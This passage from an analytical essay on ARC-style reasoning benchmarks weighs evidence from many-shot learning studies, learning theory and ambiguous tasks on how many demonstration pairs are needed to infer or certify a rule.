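| R1-32B | 10.0% | 13.3% | 43.3% |

Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the largest model went from three correct answers to 13. Five solved problems are unlikely to have taught it enough mathematics to explain that gain. But its way of working visibly changed. It interrupted itself with remarks such as "Wait" an average of 414 times per problem without examples, and fewer than three times with five examples. Ge and colleagues conclude that the examples reduce overthinking.

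The first column is a little suspicious. Without examples, the 8-billion-parameter model beats the 32-billion-parameter one by a wide margin, and on another test set many of the answers given without examples contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. The low baselines probably reflect how the models behaved under that prompt more than how much mathematics they knew. That left a lot for examples to correct, and they may help less in a model that behaves well without them.

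This does not justify using fewer demonstration pairs, because ARC pairs are meant to exclude wrong rules, while a worked AIME problem illustrates a style of solution, for which one example may be enough.

### What a low count measures

Suppose each demonstration pair rules out nine in ten of the rules a solver is still considering. A solver that starts with 1,000 candidate rules is down to one after three pairs. A solver that starts with a million has 1,000 left after three pairs and needs three more to get down to one. Both learn equally well from each pair, since every pair removes the same share of the remaining candidates. But if a benchmark gives only three pairs, the first solver will pass and the second will usually fail.

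Real solvers don't treat all rules as equally likely, and real pairs are not so regular. Still, the fewer the pairs, the more a score depends on how short the solver's initial list of candidate rules was and whether the intended rule was on it. Chollet would accept this dependence if the list came from the priors he named, but a language model's list comes from training that goes well beyond them.

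Defenders can reasonably answer that a hidden task may combine familiar parts in a new way, and that assembling them correctly from three pairs takes more than recognition. Neither the review experiments nor the peacock pictures involve this kind of assembly, so they can't show that a model with a high ARC score achieved it by recognition alone.

The peacock experiment suggests a way to find out. Each ARC task could have a twin whose rule is equally simple but less expected, with three pairs for each task. If a solver did well on the expected rules and badly on their twins, its score would depend more on prior knowledge than on what it learned from the pairs.

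## The case that learning a new rule takes dozens of examples

If success from three demonstration pairs depends mostly on what a solver already knows, a rule that is new to it should take more examples to learn. Those who think learning a new rule takes dozens of examples expect accuracy to keep rising well past five pairs.

Early language models such as GPT-3 had too little room in the prompt to test this, but by 2024 several models accepted 128,000 tokens, and some of Google's Gemini models two million. That year Agarwal and colleagues, in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, put hundreds or thousands of examples in a single prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, report that this substantially improved on few-shot prompts across various tasks, but Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MIR-Bench*, note that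 on many of Agarwal's tasks more examples were not always better.

Most of the studies that followed used classification. They are weak evidence about learning new rules, since Min and colleagues had found that models classify almost as well with random labels in the prompt as with correct ones. A better test uses a rule that the model can learn only from the examples.

### Hidden functions

Yan and colleagues built such a test from 693 short programs taken from collections of coding exercises. A model is given 4 to 2,048 randomly drawn input-output pairs, but not the program itself, and has to produce the output for a new input. Only an exact match counts, as on ARC.

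One of the researchers' programs sorts climbing grades, with VB first, then V0, then V0+, and the rest in numerical order. While rating how hard the programs were to guess, the researchers showed a language model three examples of this one. The model gave alphabetical order as the rule and put VB last, even though one of the examples had VB at the front.

The main experiment tested 15 models of the time. The best, OpenAI's o1-mini, stayed below 70% accuracy, and most stayed below 40%. Scores generally rose with more examples, but for most models they often leveled off by 256, even though the prompt had room for more. To see which programs benefited from more examples, Yan and colleagues averaged the accuracy of five models and compared the results at roughly 4 to 32 examples with those at roughly 32 to 128.

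| Type of program | Number of programs | Change with more examples (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting characters in a string | 36 | +32.7 |
| Comparing strings | 13 | +25.5 |
| Removing duplicates from a list | 6 | +13.6 |
| All programs | 693 | +9.2 |
| Finding the largest or smallest item | 30 | −2.4 |
| Sorting a list | 16 | −4.1 |
| Geometric calculation | 4 | −11.0 |
| Summation | 5 | −12.8 |

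The average gain of nine points supports the "dozens" view, though it is smaller than one might expect. It also slightly overstates the benefit, because the researchers had already excluded every program that all five models failed at every number of examples, and more examples made no difference on those programs. The two largest drops come from nine programs in total, with ten test inputs each, so I would not read much into their size, but they do show that more examples don't always help.

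Yan and colleagues found two kinds of program that did not benefit from more examples. Some were so simple that a long list of examples led the models to overcomplicated guesses. One such program counts the steps needed to reduce a number to zero by halving it when it is even and subtracting 1 when it is odd. They call this program straightforward, though few people would guess it from seeing 68037 turn into 23. Other programs were too hard to guess from any number of examples, such as one that computes where a ball ends up after bouncing around a board.

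Extra examples helped even less when models wrote a program and ran it, as many ARC solvers do. On 300 programs chosen because more examples seemed likely to help, GPT-4o's score rose from 51.8% with 16 examples to 56.7% with 256 when it answered directly, but only from 53.0% to 53.8% when it wrote code. However, the method ran the model's code without first checking it against the examples, and a program search would gain most from extra examples during that check.

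### Altered arithmetic

In O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, the hidden rule is a change to ordinary arithmetic. There are nine kinds of change. A plus sign may mean "times", for instance, or every result may be 5 too high, or the digits of each number may run backwards. The model sees up to 512 worked sums and then has to solve a new one. These are the percentages correct for four of the 11 models:

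| Model | No examples | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.9 | 46.9 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 16.9 |

Scores reach nearly 20% without examples because the altered rule happens to give the ordinary answer in about a fifth of the questions, as 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 both equal 4.

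O'Brien and colleagues report that the two GPT-5 models level off at around 32 examples. That is well above ARC's three, but GPT-5 had made about four fifths of its total improvement by the eighth example. Some of its early errors were also reasonable, because it had found a rule that fitted the examples but wasn't the intended one. Such errors accounted for 59 percentage points of GPT-5's wrong answers with a single example, and almost none from 16 examples on. The early improvement therefore partly reflects how little one sum reveals about the rule, and only the later improvement clearly reflects how well the model learns.

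Weaker models did better with a sentence explaining the rule than with hundreds of examples. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% with the rule and no examples, and 47.3% with 512 examples and no rule. GPT-5 did slightly better with the examples, scoring 87.7% against 83.7% with the rule.

Another experiment in the same paper fits poorly with the view that learning a new rule takes dozens of examples. The researchers replaced the arithmetic signs with capital letters, so the model had to work out which operation A stood for in a problem like "5 A 4". Qwen2.5 72B got 96.4% of these right with eight examples. When a familiar sign stood for a different operation, it got only 28.8% with eight examples and 44.5% with 512. Both versions require the model to match symbols to operations it already knows, but the second also requires it to ignore the sign's usual meaning.

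Much of the need for more examples in this benchmark therefore comes from conflict with old habits, so a high number of examples doesn't measure how new a rule is. The letter version doesn't show that models learn wholly new operations quickly, though, because addition and multiplication were already familiar.

### Why the levelling-off points differ

Three other studies found quite different curves. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues, 2026) tested two Gemini and two DeepSeek models on arithmetic in which addition comes before multiplication, so that 3 + 2 × 4 equals 20. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on problems from chemistry and biology. *MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on classifying rows of data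 from 32 real datasets, with the column names removed.

| Task | Does the prompt state the rule? | Where accuracy levelled off | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums with addition first | yes | about 10 examples, usually falling past 50 | Fioravanti and colleagues |
| Altered arithmetic | no | about 32 for the GPT-5 models | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Hidden programs | no | often by 256 | Yan and colleagues |
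| Predicting the product of a chemical reaction | no | no common point: GPT-4.1 rose, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no trend | Lin and colleagues |
| Transforming a DNA sequence | no | flat for all three models | Lin and colleagues |
| Classifying rows of data | no | nearly flat from 16 for GPT-5 mini | Dong and colleagues |

The lowest figure, ten, comes from the only task in which the model didn't have to find the rule. The prompt included the rule, that addition had priority, and the examples showed each step of the working. At most, the examples could help a model apply an unfamiliar rule consistently, so this result is weak evidence about how many pairs an ARC task should have.

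The tasks also differ in how much one example reveals. If every result is 5 too high, a single sum is almost enough to identify the rule. But if a program has an exception that affects one input in 20, three random examples will miss it about 86% of the time, and 64 will miss it about 4% of the time. Someone choosing the examples by hand could include the exception.

ARC's designers choose their pairs by hand, whereas Yan and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues drew theirs at random. Choosing examples well can improve accuracy. On one set of sums, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.5% with ten random examples and 87.0% with ten simpler ones picked from sums it had got wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared chosen and random examples on nine language datasets, using between 4 and 128 at a time. The chosen sets did better by about 4% on two large open models and about 2% on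 five commercial ones. These gains are modest, but neither method picked examples specifically to rule out wrong answers, as a puzzle designer would.

The rest of the difference comes from the solver. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 mini improved only from 57.8% with 8 examples to 62.5% with 512. On the same data, a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, improved from 59.1% to 77.7%. The later examples therefore contained useful information, but GPT-5 mini made little use of it. The researchers then trained a small Qwen model further on about three million artificial datasets. Over the same range of examples, its score rose from 51.8% to 60.1% before this training and from 58.4% to 75.3% afterwards.

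The levelling-off point therefore depends on the particular solver and set of examples, so it isn't the number of examples that the rule requires. A solver that succeeds with three examples may have already known most of the rule, had better examples, or made better use of them.

### When more examples do harm

Some models got worse as the prompt grew. On the altered arithmetic, Llama3 8B improved moderately, then dropped sharply after 128 examples. OpenAI's o3-mini fell only slightly, from 59.6% with 64 rows of data to 58.8% with 512. Claude 3.5 Haiku got worse on chemical reactions, but that test had only 30 reactions.

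Prompt length is part of the explanation. With 2,048 examples, 11% of Yan and colleagues' prompts were too long for o1-mini. But several models stopped improving with far fewer examples, so the researchers also tested prompts padded with copies of 16 examples. They either repeated all 16 equally or repeated one many times and included the other 15 once each. If the models had trouble finding useful examples in a long prompt, they should have done worse when 15 examples were mixed in with many copies of one, but in general they did not. Yan and colleagues conclude that having to combine so much information distracts the models.

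These declines mostly begin after dozens of examples, so they are no reason to stop at three examples. They suggest, though, that a benchmark with hundreds of pairs per task would partly measure how well a solver handles long prompts.

Training with many examples can have its own drawback. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (August 2026), Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi trained very small models from scratch with different numbers of examples per prompt. They tested each model with examples of the correct rule and then with examples that consistently followed a wrong one. In one task, for instance, the model should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, but the misleading examples left both digits unchanged.

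On this task and on string operations, the models that had trained with more examples were more easily misled. They had come to rely on the prompt instead of learning the rule, a problem Uzunoglu and colleagues call "context addiction". The effect was absent in single-digit arithmetic and barely appeared in a simple letter-shifting cipher.

This is a drawback for most uses of a language model, since prompts can contain mistakes. It matters less on ARC, where the pairs define the rule and a solver should follow them even when they contradict its expectations. The experiment gives reason for caution in how models are trained, but it has little bearing on how many pairs a test should show them.

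### From text to grids

An altered sum gives the solver one number to learn from, while a typical ARC output has about 90 cells, so three pairs specify around 270 cell values. One could argue that three pairs therefore amount to hundreds of examples, and that a grid task needs fewer pairs than the results from text and arithmetic suggest.

For some rules, a single demonstration pair can contain many examples. If a task replaces each colour with another according to a fixed code, every cell is an example of the code. But for a rule such as "recolour the largest object", each pair shows only one choice of object, however many cells the object has, so three pairs give only three examples.

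Models may not benefit even when one example contains many smaller ones. Lin and colleagues had three models translate DNA into amino acids using an invented genetic code, in which each group of three DNA letters stands for one amino acid. A sequence of 300 letters contains 100 groups, and the five examples in the prompt covered every group in the test sequence. The models still scored only between 5% and 12%, compared with 21% to 31% using the real genetic code, which was in their training data.

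The same paper also compared many short examples with a few long ones, keeping the total length equal. GPT-4.1 scored 36.9% with 64 sequences of 100 letters and 25.6% with four sequences of 1,600. The other two models showed a similar gap. Part of the gap may come from longer test sequences, if those grew along with the examples. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that one large grid is as useful as many small ones.

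The results for strings are harder to interpret. Programs that change strings benefited most from extra examples, and Yan and colleagues suggest this is because each character works as a small example of its own. But the same reasoning could equally predict that such programs would need fewer examples, since each example contains so much information. If grids behave like strings, giving more than three pairs could raise accuracy considerably.

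Most of these experiments also used models from 2024 and 2025, which did far worse on ARC than the best models now do with the same small number of pairs. The newer models may not need dozens of examples. Varying the number of pairs in ARC-style tasks, for example from 3 to 24, is a more direct test than any experiment with strings or sums.

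## The case that a few pairs leave several rules possible

On the altered sums, many of GPT-5's early mistakes came from rules that fitted every example it had seen. A faster learner could have made the same mistakes, because the examples did not yet distinguish those rules from the intended one. People who hold the third view expect the same on ARC. They accept that solvers can succeed with three pairs but point out that three pairs often fit more than one rule.

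### The arithmetic of elimination

Suppose a solver is considering N wrong rules, and each has a chance p of giving the right output for a randomly chosen pair. After n pairs, the number of wrong rules that still fit is about

N × pⁿ

Starting from a million wrong rules, the formula gives these numbers:

| Chance that a wrong rule fits a pair (p) | Left after one pair | Left after three pairs | Pairs needed to leave about one |
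|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 125,000 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 729,000 | 131 |

A rule that has nothing to do with the task will almost never reproduce a grid of 90 cells by luck. Its p is close to zero, so one pair is enough to rule it out. The rules that remain tend to be similar to the intended one. For example, "recolour the tallest object" and "recolour the largest object" give the same grid whenever the tallest object is also the largest. If a solver is considering 20 such rules, and each matches the intended rule on 80% of pairs, about ten will still fit after three pairs. Bringing the expected number below one would take 14 pairs. Three pairs can therefore eliminate nearly all of a million rules and still leave several that a sensible solver would consider plausible.

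The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, so that a wrong rule that fits one pair is no more likely to fit the next. Pairs that look alike break this assumption. If the tallest object is also the largest in every pair, the second and third pairs don't help distinguish a rule about height from a rule about size. In the extreme case, where all three pairs test the rules in the same way, 10,000 of the million rules would remain at p = 0.01, instead of one. The guide's miniature task has a mild form of this problem, because its coloured cell is in the left-hand column in every pair. A designer who deliberately varies the pairs can rule out more wrong rules than the formula predicts.

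### Random examples and chosen ones

Learning theory has a standard answer to how many random examples are enough, often called the Occam bound:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the tolerated error rate, δ is the accepted risk of choosing a rule with a higher error rate, and m is the number of examples. The bound follows from the elimination formula. A rule with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). Multiplying e^(−εm) by |H| gives an upper limit on the chance that any such rule fits all m examples, and setting that limit equal to δ gives m.

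For 2²⁰ rules (about a million), a tolerated error of 10% and 95% confidence, the bound is (13.9 + 3.0) / 0.1, or 169 examples. This is conservative because it has to hold for a learner that picks any rule that fits the examples. But even a single wrong rule that fails on one input in ten would pass three random examples 73% of the time.

The number falls sharply when a teacher picks the examples. Goldman and Kearns, in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced the teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples a teacher needs to single out any rule in a given class. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the value for conjunctions, rules that require several features at once, such as "red and square". If r of the n features matter, the teaching dimension is the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1.

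Suppose objects have 20 yes-or-no features and the rule is "red and square". The teacher first shows two objects that satisfy the rule and differ in all 18 other features, which proves that none of those features matters. Then the teacher shows an object that fails only because it isn't red, and another that fails only because it isn't square. These four examples identify the rule exactly from about 3.5 billion possibilities, since each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored. The Occam bound would call for 250 random examples just to get within 10% error.

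The four examples identify the rule only if the learner knows that it is a conjunction. A learner who also considers rules like "either red and square, or exactly this other object" could not rule them all out. ARC has no agreed list of possible rules, so no set of pairs can single out a rule in this strict sense.

A learner can also learn more from the same examples by considering how someone chose them. In the number game, an experiment by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that satisfy a hidden rule, and judge which other numbers satisfy it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people strongly favour "powers of two". "Even numbers" also fits all four examples, so ruling out rules that don't fit can't explain their preference.

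Tenenbaum's explanation is Bayesian. If the examples are drawn at random from the numbers that satisfy the rule, each of those numbers has a 1 in 50 chance of being drawn under "even numbers" and a 1 in 7 chance under "powers of two". Four examples therefore favour powers of two by (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1, before the learner considers how plausible each rule was initially. A learner who thinks a helpful teacher chose the numbers can favour powers of two even more strongly, because a teacher who meant "even numbers" would probably have included a number like 10 or 38.

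ARC's designers can use so few pairs because, like teachers, they know the rule and can choose pairs that exclude the most likely alternatives. To distinguish "largest" from "tallest", a designer can put a tall, thin object next to a short, bulky one. The objects that the rule leaves unchanged serve as counterexamples within the pair. The solver can assume that a person chose the pairs carefully and that anything they all have in common is probably deliberate.

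Both advantages have limits. A designer can exclude only the rival rules they think of, and the pairs may share a feature by accident.

### Tasks with two readings

Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, analyse a task (3a301edc) in which all five pairs are consistent with two rules. Each grid has one shape inside another, and the solver must draw a new border around them. The difficulty is deciding how thick to make the border.

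One rule sets the border's thickness from the inner shape. The thickness equals the side of a square, or one cell less than the shorter side of a rectangle. The other rule uses the larger of two numbers, the gap between the shapes and the difference between the code numbers of their colours, except that a single-cell inner shape always gets a border one cell thick.

| Pair | Inner shape | Thickness by the shape rule | Thickness by the arithmetic rule | Correct thickness |
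|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 × 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 × 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test | 4 × 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Moghe and Chin gave the task to a system in which some copies of a language model describe patterns in the pairs, while five others write programs and check them against the pairs. All five programs used the arithmetic rule and fitted every pair, but drew the border one cell too thick on the test. Because the programs already fitted every pair, checking them again could not have revealed the mistake.

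Someone looking at the coloured grids would hardly think of the arithmetic rule, because the code numbers exist only in the data and subtracting one colour from another is not among the Core Knowledge priors. The pairs therefore seem sufficient for a solver with the right priors to reject that rule, but they don't fully settle the shape rule. Its clause about rectangles depends on pair 1 alone, where "half the longer side" would also give a thickness of 2. If the test had used a rectangle instead of a square, a solver with the right general idea could still have drawn the wrong border.

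The same study gives a rough idea of how often a program fits the pairs but fails the test. With an improved version of the system, 65.8% of 1,983 attempts to write a program produced one that fitted every pair, but about 56% of all the programs gave the right test output. At least one in seven of the programs that fitted every pair must therefore have failed the test. This doesn't mean that one task in seven is ambiguous, because a program can also fit the pairs by handling one of them as a special case, or contain a bug that only the test input exposes.

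*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* describes an ambiguous task for which it is harder to blame the solver. Blue lines extend across the grid, and red boxes in their path turn blue. The three pairs leave it unclear what should happen when a line touches a box without going through it, which occurs in the test input. "Turn the box blue if a line goes through it" and "turn it blue if a line touches it" are equally short and natural, and Core Knowledge doesn't favour either. The paper's model, a small image network trained only on ARC puzzles, first gave an answer matching the first rule, then one matching the second.

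A fourth pair might not have helped, since it might not have had a line touching a box either. A designer could have settled the question without adding any pairs by making a line touch a box in one of the existing three.

### How far a rule extends

The pairs can also leave unclear which inputs a rule is meant to cover. In task a85d4709, every grid is three cells by three and has one grey cell in each row. The position of that cell (left, middle or right) determines which of three colours the whole row takes. The pairs don't show what to do with a grid seven cells wide.

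Two researchers had to choose a rule, because each wrote a procedural generator for the task. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) describes RE-ARC, a set of generators for all 400 public training tasks. Hodel removed any limit that the original pairs shared but the rule didn't seem to need, such as a fixed grid size or number of objects. For this task, RE-ARC allows wider grids, divides each row into three regions, and colours the row according to the region that contains the odd cell. Moffitt's *ARC-GEN* generators stay close to the originals, so the grids remain three by three.

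Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) use this task in *PotARCin* to illustrate the problem. They note that the wider version is consistent with the pairs, but that a solver would have little reason to infer it. Players of the number game would reason the same way. If the rule applied to grids of any width, it would be odd for every pair to be exactly three cells wide.

Hodel tried to interpret each rule as broadly as possible while still letting most people who had seen only the original pairs solve any new example within three guesses. He acknowledges that this is not guaranteed, and that the true logic of a task "is not well-defined". For each task, RE-ARC also includes a program that turns any valid input into its output. Hodel lists exceptions for 11 of the 400 tasks. In five, either the original examples contained errors or he slightly changed the rule, and in the other six his program fails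 on one original example.

*ARC-GEN* compares these programs with those of BARC, another project that generates ARC-style data and covers 108 of the 400 tasks. Moffitt ran each project's solution programs on the pairs that the other generators produced.

| Solution programs from | Pairs from | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| BARC | RE-ARC | 4 of 108 (3.7%) |
| RE-ARC | BARC | 65 of 400 (16.25%) |
| BARC | *ARC-GEN* | 108 of 108 |
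| RE-ARC | *ARC-GEN* | 400 of 400 |

The 16.25% figure is misleadingly low because it counts the 292 tasks for which BARC has no pairs as failures. Of the 108 tasks BARC covers, 65 succeed, or about 60%. Ambiguity does not explain all of the remaining disagreement, since Moffitt reports that nearly a third of BARC's generators produce incorrect results.

The figure of 3.7% is more informative. BARC's programs were right on every *ARC-GEN* pair for the tasks they cover, so they handled the original puzzles correctly, but nearly all of them failed when RE-ARC changed the grid sizes, colours or numbers of objects. Beger and colleagues found the same pattern in programs written by five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between 57% and 79% of the programs were right on pairs that resembled the originals, but only about 3% were right on RE-ARC's wider range.

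These results support a limited version of the third view. People and models given the same few pairs mostly agree on inputs that resemble those pairs, but disagree on other inputs. How much this matters for a benchmark depends on how much its test inputs differ from the pairs. ARC's test inputs often differ a little, as in the puzzle with the yellow holes, where only the test input had three hollow rectangles.

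### Inferring a rule and certifying a program

Google's 2025 Code Golf Championship shows how many pairs it can take to check an answer rather than find one. Entrants had to write the shortest Python program they could for each of the 400 public training tasks. A program could have passed a check based on the original pairs by storing their output grids, for instance as one very large integer or a compressed string. Moffitt had seen similar tricks in earlier contests.

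The organisers therefore generated 100,000 pairs with *ARC-GEN*, about 250 per task, and a program had to get every one of them right. An entrant could still have stored all the answers, but the program would have been far too long to win.

If a program passes three random pairs, the elimination formula lets us conclude with 95% confidence only that it errs on fewer than 63% of inputs, because a program with that error rate would pass all three about one time in 20. After 250 pairs, the limit falls to about 1.2%. Beger and colleagues checked programs on roughly 250 stored pairs per task, plus 50 fresh ones. For 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4's program had passed, they then tried up to 10,000 more pairs, and none of the programs failed. They had chosen tasks on which the model did well in all their tests, so weaker programs might have needed more checking.

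Certifying a program takes more pairs than inferring a rule because the check must also reject programs that nobody would consider a reasonable reading of the task. For example, a table of stored answers fits the original pairs perfectly, but a person solving the puzzle never considers it because it gives no answer for the test input. Many of the programs that the contest's extra pairs rule out are ones that a solver's priors would already exclude.

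The figure of 250 is therefore a poor argument for giving ARC tasks hundreds of demonstration pairs, though it is a better one against assuming that a program is correct because it fits three. Even thousands of pairs test a program only on the kind of input that the generator produces. A program for a85d4709 could pass on 10,000 three-by-three grids and still give a different answer from Hodel's on a wider grid.

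### What priors and extra attempts can settle

Designers can accept all of this and still defend three pairs. They reply that no person would think of most of the rules that fit, so shared priors rule them out, and that the solver has more than one attempt where two natural readings remain. Chollet gave slight ambiguity as one reason for originally allowing three attempts. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, gives the same reason for the two attempts allowed on ARC-AGI-2, and notes that the benchmark's human testing also used two.

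The scores suggest that few tasks leave several rules equally possible. Nearly every public task in *H-ARC* had at least one solver, and the best models now fail very few. If one task in ten had four equally good readings, two attempts would cover half of those readings, so a solver that understood every task perfectly would still average only 95%. ARC-AGI-1 scores of 98.5% suggest that such tasks are rarer than one in ten.

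However, the priors behind those scores may not be the ones the designers intended. A model trained on hundreds of public ARC tasks can learn which rules ARC designers usually intend, which would help it choose a rule when Core Knowledge leaves several possible.

Shared priors can also mislead people, as they did in the CogARC task with three popular wrong answers. Even a person who thought of all three and the right one could submit only two of those four answers under the current competition rules.

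The benefit of a second attempt also seems modest. The image network in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* ranks its candidate answers by a vote over 510 shifted and rescaled views of the test input. It solves 49.8% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with one attempt and 54.5% with two. With 300 attempts it would solve 66.3%, so in many tasks the right answer is among its candidates but ranked too low. The second attempt added 2.75 points in the first version of Moghe and Chin's system. People in *H-ARC* gained about 16 points on the evaluation set from two extra attempts, but they learned after each attempt whether it was right, and some of them were probably correcting slips. We can't tell from these figures how many first attempts failed because the task was ambiguous and how many were ordinary mistakes.

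A second attempt is useful only if the solver has a second rule to try. On task 3a301edc, all five programs in Moghe and Chin's first system produced the same wrong grid, so the system had nothing else to submit. In the improved version, a program-writer could request a new pattern search if its rule seemed doubtful. Four of the five program-writers kept the arithmetic rule, while the fifth requested patterns based on shape and found the other rule.

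All five programs again fitted every pair, so the system could not rank them by their scores on the pairs. It solved the task because it merged identical test outputs before choosing two to submit. Without that step, it would have submitted the same wrong grid twice.

Land's solver for ARC-AGI-2 produces up to 29 candidate answers from text, images and code, then has other models compare the reasoning behind all of them and pick two. This method solved seven more instances than choosing the most common answers. When several rules fit the pairs, the most popular one is evidently not always the intended one.

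Extra attempts also change what a correct answer means. In the task with the blue lines, a solver that submits both readings gets credit without showing that it knows which is right. If one of the pairs had included a box that a line only touches, a single attempt would have been enough, and the solver would have had to get the rule right.

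## What changes with more pairs or more test inputs

If three demonstration pairs don't fully determine the rule, a solver can get one test input right and still fail on the next. Suppose the solver's rule gives the same output as the intended one on 80% of inputs. It will pass a single test input 80% of the time, three test inputs 51% of the time, and ten only 11% of the time. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks have just one test input, so such a rule usually passes. ConceptARC-100, released in November 2026, has ten test inputs per task. Programs generate its examples, which also made it possible to test what happens when a solver gets more than three pairs.

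### Ten test inputs per task

Mondorf and colleagues built each of the 1,600 tasks from three parts. A layout arranges the objects, for example a hollow yellow rectangle among red markers. A selector picks what to change, such as the objects inside the rectangle, and an action changes it, perhaps by turning them green. For some tasks, the generator also had to vary the shapes, orientations or counts across the three pairs, and to include in those pairs any configuration that would appear in the test.

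Even so, a research assistant who reviewed every task rejected 6.2% of them, either because the examples applied the rule inconsistently or because the three pairs left it ambiguous. Mondorf and colleagues corrected these, and a second reviewer then found problems with only four tasks in 1,600. But the reviewers could see the ten test examples beside the pairs when they judged ambiguity, and seeing a rule applied ten more times can make it look obvious. Asking people to solve the tasks from the pairs alone would be a stricter check.

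The researchers tested eight open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download), allowing one attempt at each test input. The best was Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its results fall between two simple patterns:

| | Test inputs right | At least one of the ten right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.48% | 93.21% of tasks | 23.17% of tasks |
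| Expected if each success were independent | 63.48% | almost 100% | about 1% |
| Expected if the model wholly found or wholly missed each rule | 63.48% | about 63% | about 63% |

The model fully solves clearly more tasks than it would if its successes on individual test inputs were independent. Differences in difficulty between concepts could explain some of this gap, but only a little. Repeating the independence calculation for each of the 16 concepts, using the model's accuracy on that concept, gives an average of only about 4% of tasks fully solved.

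The result is also far from the all-or-nothing pattern, and slips in drawing the grid don't fully explain why. Beger and colleagues found that models do sometimes write down a correct rule and then give an answer that contradicts it. If Qwen3.5-27B found the rule in 70% of tasks and drew 90% of those grids correctly, it would get 63% of test inputs right and all ten right in 24% of tasks, which is very close to the actual results. But it would get at least one right in only 70% of tasks, and it actually did so in 93%. So in roughly a quarter of tasks, the model got at least one test input right without a rule it could rely on.

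Each prompt contained the three pairs and a single test input, so the model had to work out the rule afresh ten times. The uneven results may have arisen because it sometimes found the intended rule and sometimes a different one, rather than applying one partly correct rule throughout. Running the same test input many times would show how much of the unevenness comes from this variation between attempts.

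Mondorf and colleagues also considered whether flaws in the tasks caused the failures. In 68.88% of tasks, every test input was solved by at least one model, about three times the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-27B solved fully. Unsolvable test inputs are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. The result is weaker evidence against ambiguity, because if the demonstration pairs allowed two natural readings, some models would answer according to one and some according to the other, and the pooled results would still make the task look solvable.

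The unevenness also appears in handmade tasks. In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) tested VARC, the small image network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, on the original ConceptARC. With one attempt, it got 47.1% of test inputs right but solved all three in only 23.8% of tasks. If successes were independent, it would have solved all three in about 10%. On ARC-AGI-1, the per-input and per-task scores differed by only 0.3 percentage points, because so few tasks have a second test input.

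People may also be uneven across a task's test inputs, but the large human studies didn't measure this. *H-ARC* scored people on only the first test input of each task, and Moskvichev and colleagues showed each participant only one of a task's three. There is therefore no human score to compare with the all-ten figure for Qwen3.5-27B. A person who understood every rule but drew only 95% of grids correctly would complete all ten in only 60% of tasks.

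### From 3 pairs to 24

Mondorf and colleagues suspected that solvers were learning partial rules or shortcuts because they had only three pairs to learn from. To test this, they trained VARC, a network with 18 million parameters, from scratch on the pairs from all 1,600 tasks together. For each task, VARC learned a task embedding, a list of 512 numbers meant to encode the rule. The researchers then generated 21 more pairs per task, trained the network again and gave it the same test inputs.

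| Solver | Pairs per task | Test inputs right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARC | 3 | 17.59% | 2% |
| VARC | 24 | 77.4% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 | 63.48% | 23.17% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 3 | 7.43% | 0.1% |

With 24 pairs, VARC overtook every language model in the study, though it had eight times as many examples of each rule as they did. It also became much more consistent. If it had either fully learned or fully missed each rule, the last two columns would be equal. With three pairs, the share of tasks it fully solved was about a ninth of its accuracy on single inputs, and with 24 it was three quarters. VARC uses the same trained network and embedding for all ten test inputs, so its inconsistency can't come from working out the rule again for each one. What it learned from three pairs worked on some inputs and failed on others.

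This is direct evidence that a solver can have too few pairs, but the whole training set grew from 4,800 pairs to 38,400, not just the set for the task being tested, and all the tasks share one network. If the researchers kept the same 1,000 passes through the data, the network also received about eight times as many weight updates. Some of the improvement could therefore come from VARC getting better at grid puzzles in general.

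An experiment in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* suggests how large that effect might be. The paper trained VARC on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, adding pairs from Hodel's generators, and tested it on the evaluation tasks, which kept only their own few pairs.

| Extra pairs for each training task | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5% |
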